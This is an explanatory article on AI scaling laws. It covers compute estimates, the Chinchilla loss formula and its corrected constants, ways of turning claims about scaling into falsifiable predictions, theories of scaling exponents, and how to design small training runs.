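# Forming and testing predictions about how AI capabilities scale

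## Training runs, loss and benchmark scores: the basics

Scaling predictions are forecasts of how well a large AI model will perform, based on smaller models, models that companies have already released, or the trend of past results. Developers need them because they can usually afford only one training run at the largest size (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*), so they have to choose the size of the model and the amount of text before the run starts. People outside the laboratories want the forecasts so they can know what a model will be able to do before anyone builds it.

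When developers enlarge a language model and its training data together, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. Forecasters rely on this pattern because a formula fitted to small models often comes close to the error of a much larger one. The relationship between that error and useful abilities is much less regular.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The output depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. N is the number of parameters. During training, software runs batches of text through the model, compares its output with the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. D is the number of tokens processed this way over the whole run.

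Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It follows almost directly from N and D, by an argument that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. Running one token forward through the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out the adjustments requires a second pass, backwards through the model, at roughly twice the cost: another 4N. That is 6N operations per token, and over the whole run

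C ≈ 6ND

The 6ND estimate leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. This makes little difference for ordinary models. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in more detail for six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as it goes, provides a recent example. It finished the main training stage of its largest model on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active for any one token. Its layers contain 384 alternative blocks, and each token passes through 8 of those plus 2 that all tokens share. Parameters that a token bypasses require no arithmetic,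 so N in the formula is 23 billion, and 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 46.1 million tokens per step, the run adjusted the model's parameters about 390,000 times.

### Loss and the power law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is one half, 2.30 when p is one tenth, and zero when p is 1. The loss L is the average penalty over a body of text that the developer kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token. Loss also depends on the text and how the developer splits it into tokens, so two losses are comparable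 only if both are the same.

A quantity follows a power law in x if it has the form k/x^α, where k and α are constants. Multiplying x by ten then divides the quantity by 10^α, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of L = k/x^α gives

log L = log k − α log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Hence the logarithmic axes of nearly every scaling plot: a forecaster can lay a ruler along the small models and read off the large one.

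A straight line on log-log axes can make the gains from scaling look larger than they are. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes the same plots as a picture of poor scaling efficiency, and the arithmetic supports this. The line is still useful to forecasters because it is regular.

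### From learning curves to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu showed that error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in four fields: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of a training set, each about twice as large as the one before. Most earlier theory had led them to expect exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the exponents they measured mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, with language models near the bottom of that range. Better architectures tended to lower error across dataset sizes without increasing the exponent.

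They also described where the line should stop at each end. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With enough data, error should settle at a floor that more data can't lower, partly because the thing to be predicted is uncertain and partly because some examples are mislabeled. None of their real applications had reached that floor.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended the work from data to parameters and compute, using language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss depended strongly on scale and only weakly on the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width. Their formulas included no minimum loss above zero, although they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They concluded from the fits that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model and only a little for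 more text. Several of the largest models that followed were big relative to the amount of text they were trained on, including DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, largely because the two groups set up their small runs differently. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion on a large model. Their fits predicted that the best use of Gopher's compute budget was a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 67.5%,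 more than seven points above Gopher.

This was a real test because the result could have gone the other way, but it changed more than the balance of parameters and text. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter adjustments) and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that these changes alone improve smaller models, so part of Chinchilla's improvement did not come from the balance of parameters and text.

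### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that came out of this work has become the usual starting point for loss forecasts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the inherent unpredictability of text, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the developer trains them. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These last two terms make up the reducible loss, and each is a power law. Because the total loss L cannot fall below E, it bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes as it nears E, but L − E can stay straight.

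Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants in the 2022 paper did not fit its own data well, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the results. From 240 data points that they recovered from a published chart, they obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. With the unrounded versions of these values one can compare the two ways of spending Gopher's budget:

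| | Gopher's allocation | Chinchilla's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| A/N^α | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| B/D^β | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss L | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Having fewer parameters raises the smaller model's loss by 0.031, and training on more text lowers it by 0.057. Most of each model's loss is the floor, the part that more parameters or text can't remove.

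The floor, E, is also the least certain number in the table. Hoffmann and colleagues had put it at 1.69, and the correction of about 0.12 is larger than either of the reducible terms in Chinchilla's column. E is estimated by fitting the curve, and nobody has measured the unpredictability of text directly, so some caution is warranted in describing E as a property of language.

If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the two reducible terms shrink together and the reducible loss becomes a power law in compute alone. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent as αβ/(α+β). With the corrected constants this is about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. The 11% above refers to the whole loss in a formula without a floor, so the two figures do not conflict.

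The best ratio under the corrected fit is around 20 training tokens per parameter, but many developers now deliberately go far beyond it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and that a small model with a long training run is cheap to use. Marin's run had about 780 tokens per active parameter, though the 20-token rule was derived from models without experts and does not carry over directly to Marin's model, which has 384.

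All five constants belong to one recipe, which is everything about the run that the developer keeps fixed or changes by a stated rule as the model grows: data, architecture, optimizer, and the schedule for the size of the adjustments. A new recipe may need new constants, which theory does not supply. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law an open question. One proposal, in Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, traces part of the loss to interference inside the network, which has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. Forecasters still take their exponents from experiments, and when they extend a line beyond the data, they assume it stays straight.

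### What people try to predict

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long main stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training broadly, as everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Inference compute is the computation used to produce answers once the model is in use, and developers can increase it, for example by generating many solutions to the same problem. Post-training and inference compute can both change a model's test scores, but the Chinchilla formula includes neither.

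The loss of a particular run is the easiest thing to forecast in a testable way, because the developer controls the recipe and the outcome is a single number on a continuous scale, available when the run ends. Before Marin's large model had finished training, Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the project had published a prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that an earlier Marin run came within 1% of the loss predicted in advance, and that the scaling laws from another set of Marin models predict runs 300 times larger to within 0.2%.

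These are good results, but errors given as percentages of total loss make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because much of the total is irreducible. In the Chinchilla column above, 1% of the loss is 0.02, which is an eighth of the reducible loss and most of the difference in loss between Chinchilla's allocation and Gopher's. Claiming an error of 0.2% is much stronger, since that is only about a fortieth of the reducible loss.

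A model's benchmark score is closer than its loss to what most people care about, but it is harder to predict. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and on multiple-choice questions it starts at the level of guessing, so no single power law can describe the whole range. The marking rule also affects how quickly scores improve. Hestness and colleagues scored the same image classifiers in two ways. When only the model's top answer counted, the error fell with an exponent of 0.31; when any of its top five answers could be right, the exponent was 0.49. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A wrong forecast can be hard to diagnose, because the error may lie in the predicted loss or in the assumed relation between loss and score, or somebody may have changed the post-training or the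 wording of the questions.

People also predict the best score that any model in the field will have reached by a given date. That score depends on how much companies spend, which methods they find, what they choose to release, and whether scores on the benchmark can still rise much, so forecasters have no fixed recipe and no N or D to put into a formula. Differences between models are naturally measured in time. Feuer, for instance, places Snowball, a smaller Marin model, nine to fifteen months behind the best models of similar size whose parameters anyone can download. A forecast about the field can still be proved clearly wrong if it names the benchmark, the score and the date, but it can't be tested repeatedly. A developer who doubts a loss forecast can train another handful of small models next week, whereas a forecaster has to wait until 2028 to check a prediction about the field in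 that year, and will get only one result.

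## Turning a claim about scaling into a prediction that can fail

People can usually keep believing that "scaling works" or that "scaling is hitting a wall" whatever the next large model does, because neither claim specifies a measure, a training recipe or a size of training run. Philosophers of science call a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, applied this standard to two versions of the scaling hypothesis and got different answers.

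### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on held-out text falls as a power law in training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that an experiment could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one.

They argue that the weak hypothesis would be wrong if losses didn't follow a power law, for instance if loss stopped falling as developers added compute. This is right in principle, but the hypothesis needs more detail than they give it. They put the exponent between 0.07 and 0.35 in one passage and between 0.1 and 0.35 in another. The range goes back to Hestness and colleagues, who varied the amount of data, not the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent for language models, 0.050, is outside both ranges, so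 read literally, the hypothesis was already false in 2020. Nobody took it that way, because the exponent depends on the formula, and a formula with a floor gives 0.18, which is well inside both ranges.

Flattening has a similar problem. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss flattens as it nears the floor E, so anyone who wants to save the formula can raise the estimate of E after seeing the result. The weak hypothesis can fail only if the forecaster has committed to a formula and its constants beforehand.

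The word "unpredictably" makes the strong hypothesis hard to test. If nobody can say which ability will appear or at what size, a larger model that shows nothing new is no evidence against the hypothesis, since the ability may appear in the next one. A correct forecast is no evidence against it either, because emergent abilities are unpredictable by definition, so the forecast ability no longer counts as emergent.

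The strong claim becomes testable once it names an ability, a measure and a range of compute. For example, someone could predict that models trained with a particular recipe will multiply four-digit numbers correctly less than 5% of the time below 10^23 FLOP, and more than 60% of the time above 10^24. This prediction is false if the smaller models already do well, or if the larger ones don't. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask researchers to preregister such forecasts and to use several measures. The general thesis is still not testable, because if the forecast about multiplication fails, a believer can still expect some other ability to appear. Making such a forecast also means giving up the claim that the ability is unpredictable, but little is lost, because "unpredictable" described the state of forecasting and not the models.

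An apparent jump may come from how the benchmark is scored, which a later section discusses. A test may also fail to measure the ability it is named after. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the example of commentators who credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150, although nobody had shown that the test measures the same thing in a language model as in people. A forecast of the score would still have been testable, but it could not have supported a conclusion about intelligence.

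### The parts of a testable prediction

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool, has most of the parts of a prediction that can fail. Midtraining is an extra stage of training, between pretraining and post-training, on a new mixture of data. For each data mixture and learning rate, the tool fits a curve to the final loss on mathematical text, using runs whose base models took between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. It then compares the curve with held-out runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. The user can switch to an alternative formula that has no floor on the loss, or fit the curve only to smaller runs, which makes the forecasts worse.

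A complete prediction for a similar ladder might look like this. The losses are made up for the example, from the corrected Chinchilla constants.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Final loss on a fixed body of held-out text |
| Recipe | One data mixture and one architecture, with a stated rule for the learning rate at each size |
| Range | Fit on 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP; forecast for 10^22 |
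| Point forecast and interval | 2.14, with a 90% interval from 2.11 to 2.17 |
| Rival hypothesis | A straight line on logarithmic axes, with no floor: 1.95 |
| Scoring rule | Absolute error for each formula; the forecast fails outside its interval |
| Accepted excuses | A hardware fault that corrupts the run, if the developer reports it before seeing the final loss |

People most often leave out the last row. Large runs go wrong in many ways, and after a miss it's easy to find something unusual about the data or the optimizer. Some of these explanations will be true, but a forecaster who can choose among them afterwards has made a prediction that can't fail. People also tend to leave out the rival hypothesis, and without it a reader can't tell whether an error of 0.03 is impressive.

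### Severe tests

A prediction can be falsifiable and still be almost certain to come true. "Ten times the compute will give a lower loss" could fail, but nearly every view of scaling implies it, so confirming it is weak evidence for any one of them. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

The example above shows how severity depends on the size of the target run. In the table below, the middle column gives the loss under the corrected Chinchilla constants when the developer splits each budget optimally between parameters and tokens. The right-hand column gives the loss from a straight line fitted to the first three rows on logarithmic axes.

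| Compute (FLOP) | Formula with a floor | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| 3 × 10^19 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| 3 × 10^20 | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.24 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 1.95 |

Within the fitted range, the two formulas differ by at most about 1%, which a little noise would hide. At 10^22 FLOP they differ by 0.19. A forecast of 2.14 ± 0.03 at that scale is a severe test because it will almost certainly fail if the straight line is true. A forecast of 2.31 ± 0.10 at 10^21 FLOP would pass whichever formula is true.

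A test is likely to catch only certain errors. Changing the compute exponent from 0.18 to one sixth would move the forecast at 10^22 by only about 0.02, so the result would stay inside the interval. Measuring the exponent requires a larger target run or a narrower forecast.

### Rewriting "scaling is hitting a wall"

The first step is to set aside the undisputed claim that returns diminish. Some people who talk about a wall mean that each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. The weak hypothesis implies this too, since each tenfold increase removes the same share of a shrinking reducible loss. Because both sides expect diminishing returns, evidence of them can't settle the argument.

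The next step is to specify what stops improving. If it is the loss, a large run with a known recipe can test the claim. Suppose a developer has fitted a curve to runs of up to 10^25 FLOP and now trains a model with 10^26. With the corrected constants, the predicted loss is 1.91 for the smaller budget and 1.88 for the larger. These constants come from much smaller runs, so a real developer would need new ones. If there is a wall at 10^25, the larger run also ends near 1.91. The difference is only 0.03, so a forecast with a 1% error would barely distinguish a wall from ordinary scaling. When the loss is this close to its floor, people can look at the same curve and disagree in good faith about whether it has hit a wall.

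If the claim is that abilities will stop improving much, the loss should fall as forecast while benchmark scores stall. Whoever makes the claim then has to name a benchmark on which scores can still rise a lot. They could predict, for example, that the loss at 10^26 FLOP will land inside its forecast interval but the benchmark score will rise by less than 2 points, when the relation between loss and score in earlier models implies a rise of 10. The two sides also have to agree in advance on what a rise of 6 points would mean.

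A third version is that developers are running out of text. Liu and Gore (2026) argue against it in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They think the number of training steps limits pretraining, and that a developer with a large and varied enough dataset may be able to keep lowering the loss by reusing it. A fairly small experiment could test this. It would train two models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each, one on fresh text throughout and the other on a billion tokens repeated twenty times. Each run would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.53 for the run on fresh text. The other run should end close to that if repeated text is as good as new, and at about 3.24 or higher if repetition adds nothing. Liu and Gore would have to say before the experiment whether a billion tokens is "large and varied enough", because otherwise they could blame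 any failed prediction on the dataset.

### Theories that predict exponents

Most forecasters get their exponents by fitting earlier runs. A theory that derives the exponent from something else, such as a property of the text, can face a harder test, because the forecaster has no constant left to adjust.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the exponent for parameters from geometry. An input to a network may consist of thousands of numbers, but suppose only d independent quantities matter for the task. This d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Picture a d-dimensional cube cut into small cells with sides of length s. There are s^(−d) cells, and N parameters can describe roughly N of them, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function inside each cell, its error there is proportional to s². The loss goes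 as the square of the error, or s⁴, which gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent can be larger than 4/d if the function has some simple structure, so strictly the theory gives a lower limit.

Sharma and Kaplan noted that the theory would be circular if they inferred the dimension d from the scaling exponent α, so they measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's last layer. They trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and 4/α was close to d. For a more demanding check, they added two teachers of dimension 3 and 6. The theory implies that a network can learn the two parts separately, so the exponent should match dimension 6 even though the combined data have dimension 9, and the measured exponent did match 6.

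The theory fit language models less well. With the parameter exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, 0.076, 4/α is about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 in a GPT-2 model. That is consistent with the inequality d ≥ 4/α but not with the equality. This was not a severe test, because with d at 90 the inequality only rules out exponents below 0.044, and their method of measuring dimension becomes unreliable above about 20.

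In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully start from the spectrum of the data, which ranks the independent patterns in a dataset by how much of the variation each accounts for. In natural data these amounts fall as a power law. Maloney and colleagues solved a simplified model mathematically and showed that this makes the loss fall as a power law too, until the spectrum runs out and the loss plateaus. Their model has no attention and performs regression, so the plateau is still a hypothesis for language models.

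In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. Suppose the k-th skill in that order is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Once the model has learned n skills, the loss from the remaining skills is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the parameter exponent is α. If every skill needs a minimum number of examples, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the number of training examples, and the data exponent is α/(α+1).

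They built an artificial task from 500 subtasks with these frequencies. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. They also grouped 10,000 token predictions from real language models by the parameters involved and checked whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. The theory implied a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They count this as rough agreement. But a slope of −1.24 corresponds to a parameter exponent of 0.24, three times the 0.083 that they measured directly. The test could hardly have failed if a difference that large counts as agreement.

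The relation between the two exponents is easier to refute. The data exponent should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent, α. Sharma and Kaplan remark that the data exponent is slightly larger in almost all published cases. For Chinchilla, the corrected parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26. Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported 0.28, which is close to that prediction, but the corrected value is 0.37. This counts against the simplest form of the model. Michaud and colleagues concede that parameters and data interact in ways the model leaves out, and that their riskiest assumption is that everything a network learns is discrete.

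Other researchers have also started from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends the idea to a game-playing program, since the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) sets out the assumptions needed to get from word frequencies to the growth of vocabulary, then to the growth of entropy, and finally to a scaling law.

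*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the sharpest prediction for language from two measurable properties of a text. First, the correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β), where β is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula. In a sample of D tokens, random variation is about D^(−1/2), so a model can only detect correlations over distances up to about D^(1/(2β)). Second, the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit, with the gap shrinking as n^(−γ). Substituting the maximum distance for n gives a reducible loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

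This gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.141 ± 0.025 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models on increasingly large samples of each and found exponents that agreed with the predictions within the error over most of the range of sample sizes. This is better evidence than the −1.24 slope because the predictions are narrow and the researchers did not tune them to the learning curves. The evidence is still limited because they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, though several architectures gave similar values, and because their datasets were only large enough for the models to use a few tens of tokens of context.

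Liu and Gore make an incompatible prediction. They argue that the exponents come from how language models are built and are the same for almost any text, at one third for data, one third for parameters and one sixth for compute. Changing the data would alter only the coefficients. They point out that the two published estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, are both close to one third. But when the data grow a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.28 leaves 28% of that part of the loss and an exponent of 0.37 leaves 18%, so counting both as agreement with one third is a lenient test. Training the same model on two very different bodies of text would be more informative, because Cagnetta and colleagues expect the exponents to differ, while Liu and Gore expect both to be one third. The experimenters would first have to agree on how often the text repeats, because Liu and Gore's argument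 concerns training that goes through the data about once.

### Hypotheses from misses and from automated search

Forecasters also get hypotheses from the errors of earlier fits. In the table of losses above, the straight line is too low in the first row, too high in the second and too low in the third. Random errors would not usually follow such a regular pattern in a longer ladder. The pattern suggests that the true curve bends, so a forecaster might add a floor to the formula. The new formula will fit the old runs better, but they can't test it because the forecaster changed the formula to fit them.

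Points that researchers leave out deserve the same treatment. Michaud and colleagues dropped the largest of seven models from their fit because it seemed to break the trend, and Liu and Gore excluded Chinchilla runs with too little training. Either choice may be right, but each amounts to a hypothesis about where the law stops holding. If the researchers state that hypothesis as a rule, other people can test it on new models.

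AI agents can now search for formulas too. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (Lin and colleagues), which gave agents the results of completed experiments in eight settings. An agent that searched over both formulas and fitting methods extrapolated better on those tasks than the laws people had derived.

Meng and colleagues made the problem harder by choosing 30 tasks on which a standard power law did badly. They asked eight AI systems to forecast the results of larger, unseen runs. They scored the forecasts with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the test results, and negative for anything worse. When the systems received all the small runs, their median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75, against 0.46 for the standard power law. The comparison favours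 the AI systems because Meng and colleagues selected the tasks for the power law's failures.

In a second version the agents had to choose which small runs to buy, at prices that reflected their compute. Median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and 32% of attempts did no better than the average or gave no usable answer, up from 11%. The agents tended to buy low-compute runs, on which rival formulas often agree. One agent had to predict how error falls with the amount of training data for 22 combinations of architecture and training method. It bought eight runs for each of four low-compute combinations and only two for each of 14 others, then used a single exponent for all of them. Its R² was −10.8, and those 14 combinations accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger runs in those groups could have shown whether the exponent applied to them.

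Automated search makes it easy to try thousands of formulas, so some will fit the known results by luck. The hidden runs in *SLDBench v2* guard against this, provided nobody uses the same scores on those runs both to choose a formula and to test it.

### The objection to extrapolation

In AI Snake Oil in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called trend extrapolation "baseless speculation". They argue that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about abilities, and no regularity guarantees that more scale will keep producing new ones. They add that a trend line doesn't show when the trend is about to end. Processor clock speeds rose for years and then stopped rising in the 2000s, as airplane speeds had in the 1970s.

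The two historical cases are warnings about forecasts that assume companies will keep pushing for the same improvements. Chip makers stopped raising clock speeds because further increases were costly and mostly pointless, and airlines came to care more about fuel than speed. A forecast of the best AI model in 2028 depends on a similar decision by AI companies, which a curve fitted to past models can't predict. But a forecast that a given recipe will reach a loss of 1.88 if somebody trains it with 10^26 FLOP doesn't depend on whether anybody will.

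The conditional forecast could still fail because the relation itself breaks down. Here too, the line alone gives no sign of this beforehand, but a theory sometimes does. Sharma and Kaplan predicted that the power law would continue to larger network sizes when the data have a higher dimension. They found roughly this in their teacher experiments, although they had to choose an artificial loss level to mark where the power law ended. Maloney and colleagues link the plateau to the extent of the data's spectrum, which a researcher could try to measure before the loss flattens.

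Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with forecasters about emergent abilities. They concede in a footnote that these abilities will be predictable if someone finds a measure that changes smoothly, but they expect such measures to be hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. Forecasters can answer this objection only by producing the measures and testing them on larger models.

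The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor need to make their own conclusion testable, just like the claims they criticize. They see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). One definition of AGI they mention is AI that can do any economically valuable job as effectively as any human, which is a start on a measure. "Scaling alone" is harder to define. Developers change their data and training methods with almost every model, so unless Narayanan and Kapoor say in advance which changes count as scaling, they could attribute any success to something else.

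## Designing the small training runs

Poor settings in the small runs can make a forecast wrong. The fitted curve then reflects the settings as well as the recipe, and the effect of the settings usually changes with size.

### Which sizes to train

When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, doubling a model's size quadruples the training compute, which is about 6ND. Lourie and colleagues point out that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. A developer can therefore run hundreds of experiments at the smallest sizes but only a few at the largest.

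*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, calls for models that span orders of magnitude in parameters, tokens or both. How closely to space them depends on the question. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, 2024) trained 16 sizes to find the best one for a given compute budget. The sizes ran from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times the one before. They kept the width between 32 and 64 times the number of layers, so the network's shape changed little. For forecasting loss, Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely spaced sizes to be more informative than many close together. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* recommends considering the number of models, their sizes and the tokens for each together, because all three draw on the same budget.

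### Trading parameters against tokens

An isoFLOP sweep finds the best way to split a budget by trying several. The developer fixes the compute C, trains models of different sizes, and gives each one C/6N tokens. If the corrected Chinchilla formula were exactly right, a sweep at 10^19 FLOP would look like this:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 million | 25.4 billion | 388 | 3.06 |
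| 131 million | 12.7 billion | 97 | 2.96 |
| 262 million | 6.4 billion | 24 | 2.93 |
| 524 million | 3.2 billion | 6 | 2.96 |
| 1.05 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.5 | 3.07 |

The developer records the size with the lowest loss, N*, repeats the sweep at other budgets, and fits N* ∝ C^a. Halving or doubling the best size raises the loss by only 0.03, so a model size somewhat off the best one does little harm. But such small differences also make N* hard to measure, because a little noise can move the lowest point to a neighbouring size. Porian and colleagues interpolated between the measured losses, repeatedly added random noise of a realistic size, and recorded how far the minimum moved. They then gave more weight in the fit to budgets with a stable minimum.

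A ladder of runs with a fixed number of tokens per parameter takes less compute, since each size needs only one token count. But it doesn't test that ratio against others, and it can't separate the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula from the data term, because parameters and tokens always rise together. The ladder is enough to forecast the loss of a larger run at the same ratio, though it is a poor basis for advice about any other ratio.

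Lourie and colleagues found a way to get several token-to-parameter ratios from one ladder with less compute. They trained each model on 32 tokens per parameter without lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and saved it at eight evenly spaced points. They then trained each saved copy for a further quarter of its training so far, lowering the learning rate almost to zero. This gives eight finished models for about 2.1 times the compute of the main run, instead of the 5.6 times that eight separate runs would have taken.

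### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it grows as about C^0.50. For a hundred times the compute, the 2020 rule gives a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 rule gives a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text.

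Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the short runs stopped before the rate had fallen much. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by copying the main features of the older setup and then correcting one thing at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

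| Setup | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also lowering the learning rate within each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

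The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their counts, which missed about 10% of the arithmetic in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. The omission shrinks a small model's recorded size and compute by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this moves the small model's point down and to the left along a line of slope 1, which makes the trend of size against compute steeper than its true slope of a half.

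Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the older setup it lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model, and at many small budgets the best run was hardly longer than that. Small models needed extra text to get through the warm-up, so the best model for a small budget looked smaller than it should have. Porian and colleagues set the warm-up to one token per parameter instead. The batch size caused a similar problem for the optimizer, because with half a million tokens in every batch, the smallest models took only a few hundred steps.

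The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached an exponent of 0.497 without it. That setup also predicted a model size for Chinchilla's compute budget that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly with algebra. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and rewrote it to exclude the embedding parameters, which translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. They then generated artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. With embeddings excluded, the relation bends at around ten million parameters, where embeddings make up half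 of the model, so it isn't a power law and the exponent depends on which sizes the researcher trains. Pearce and Song also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they left them out.

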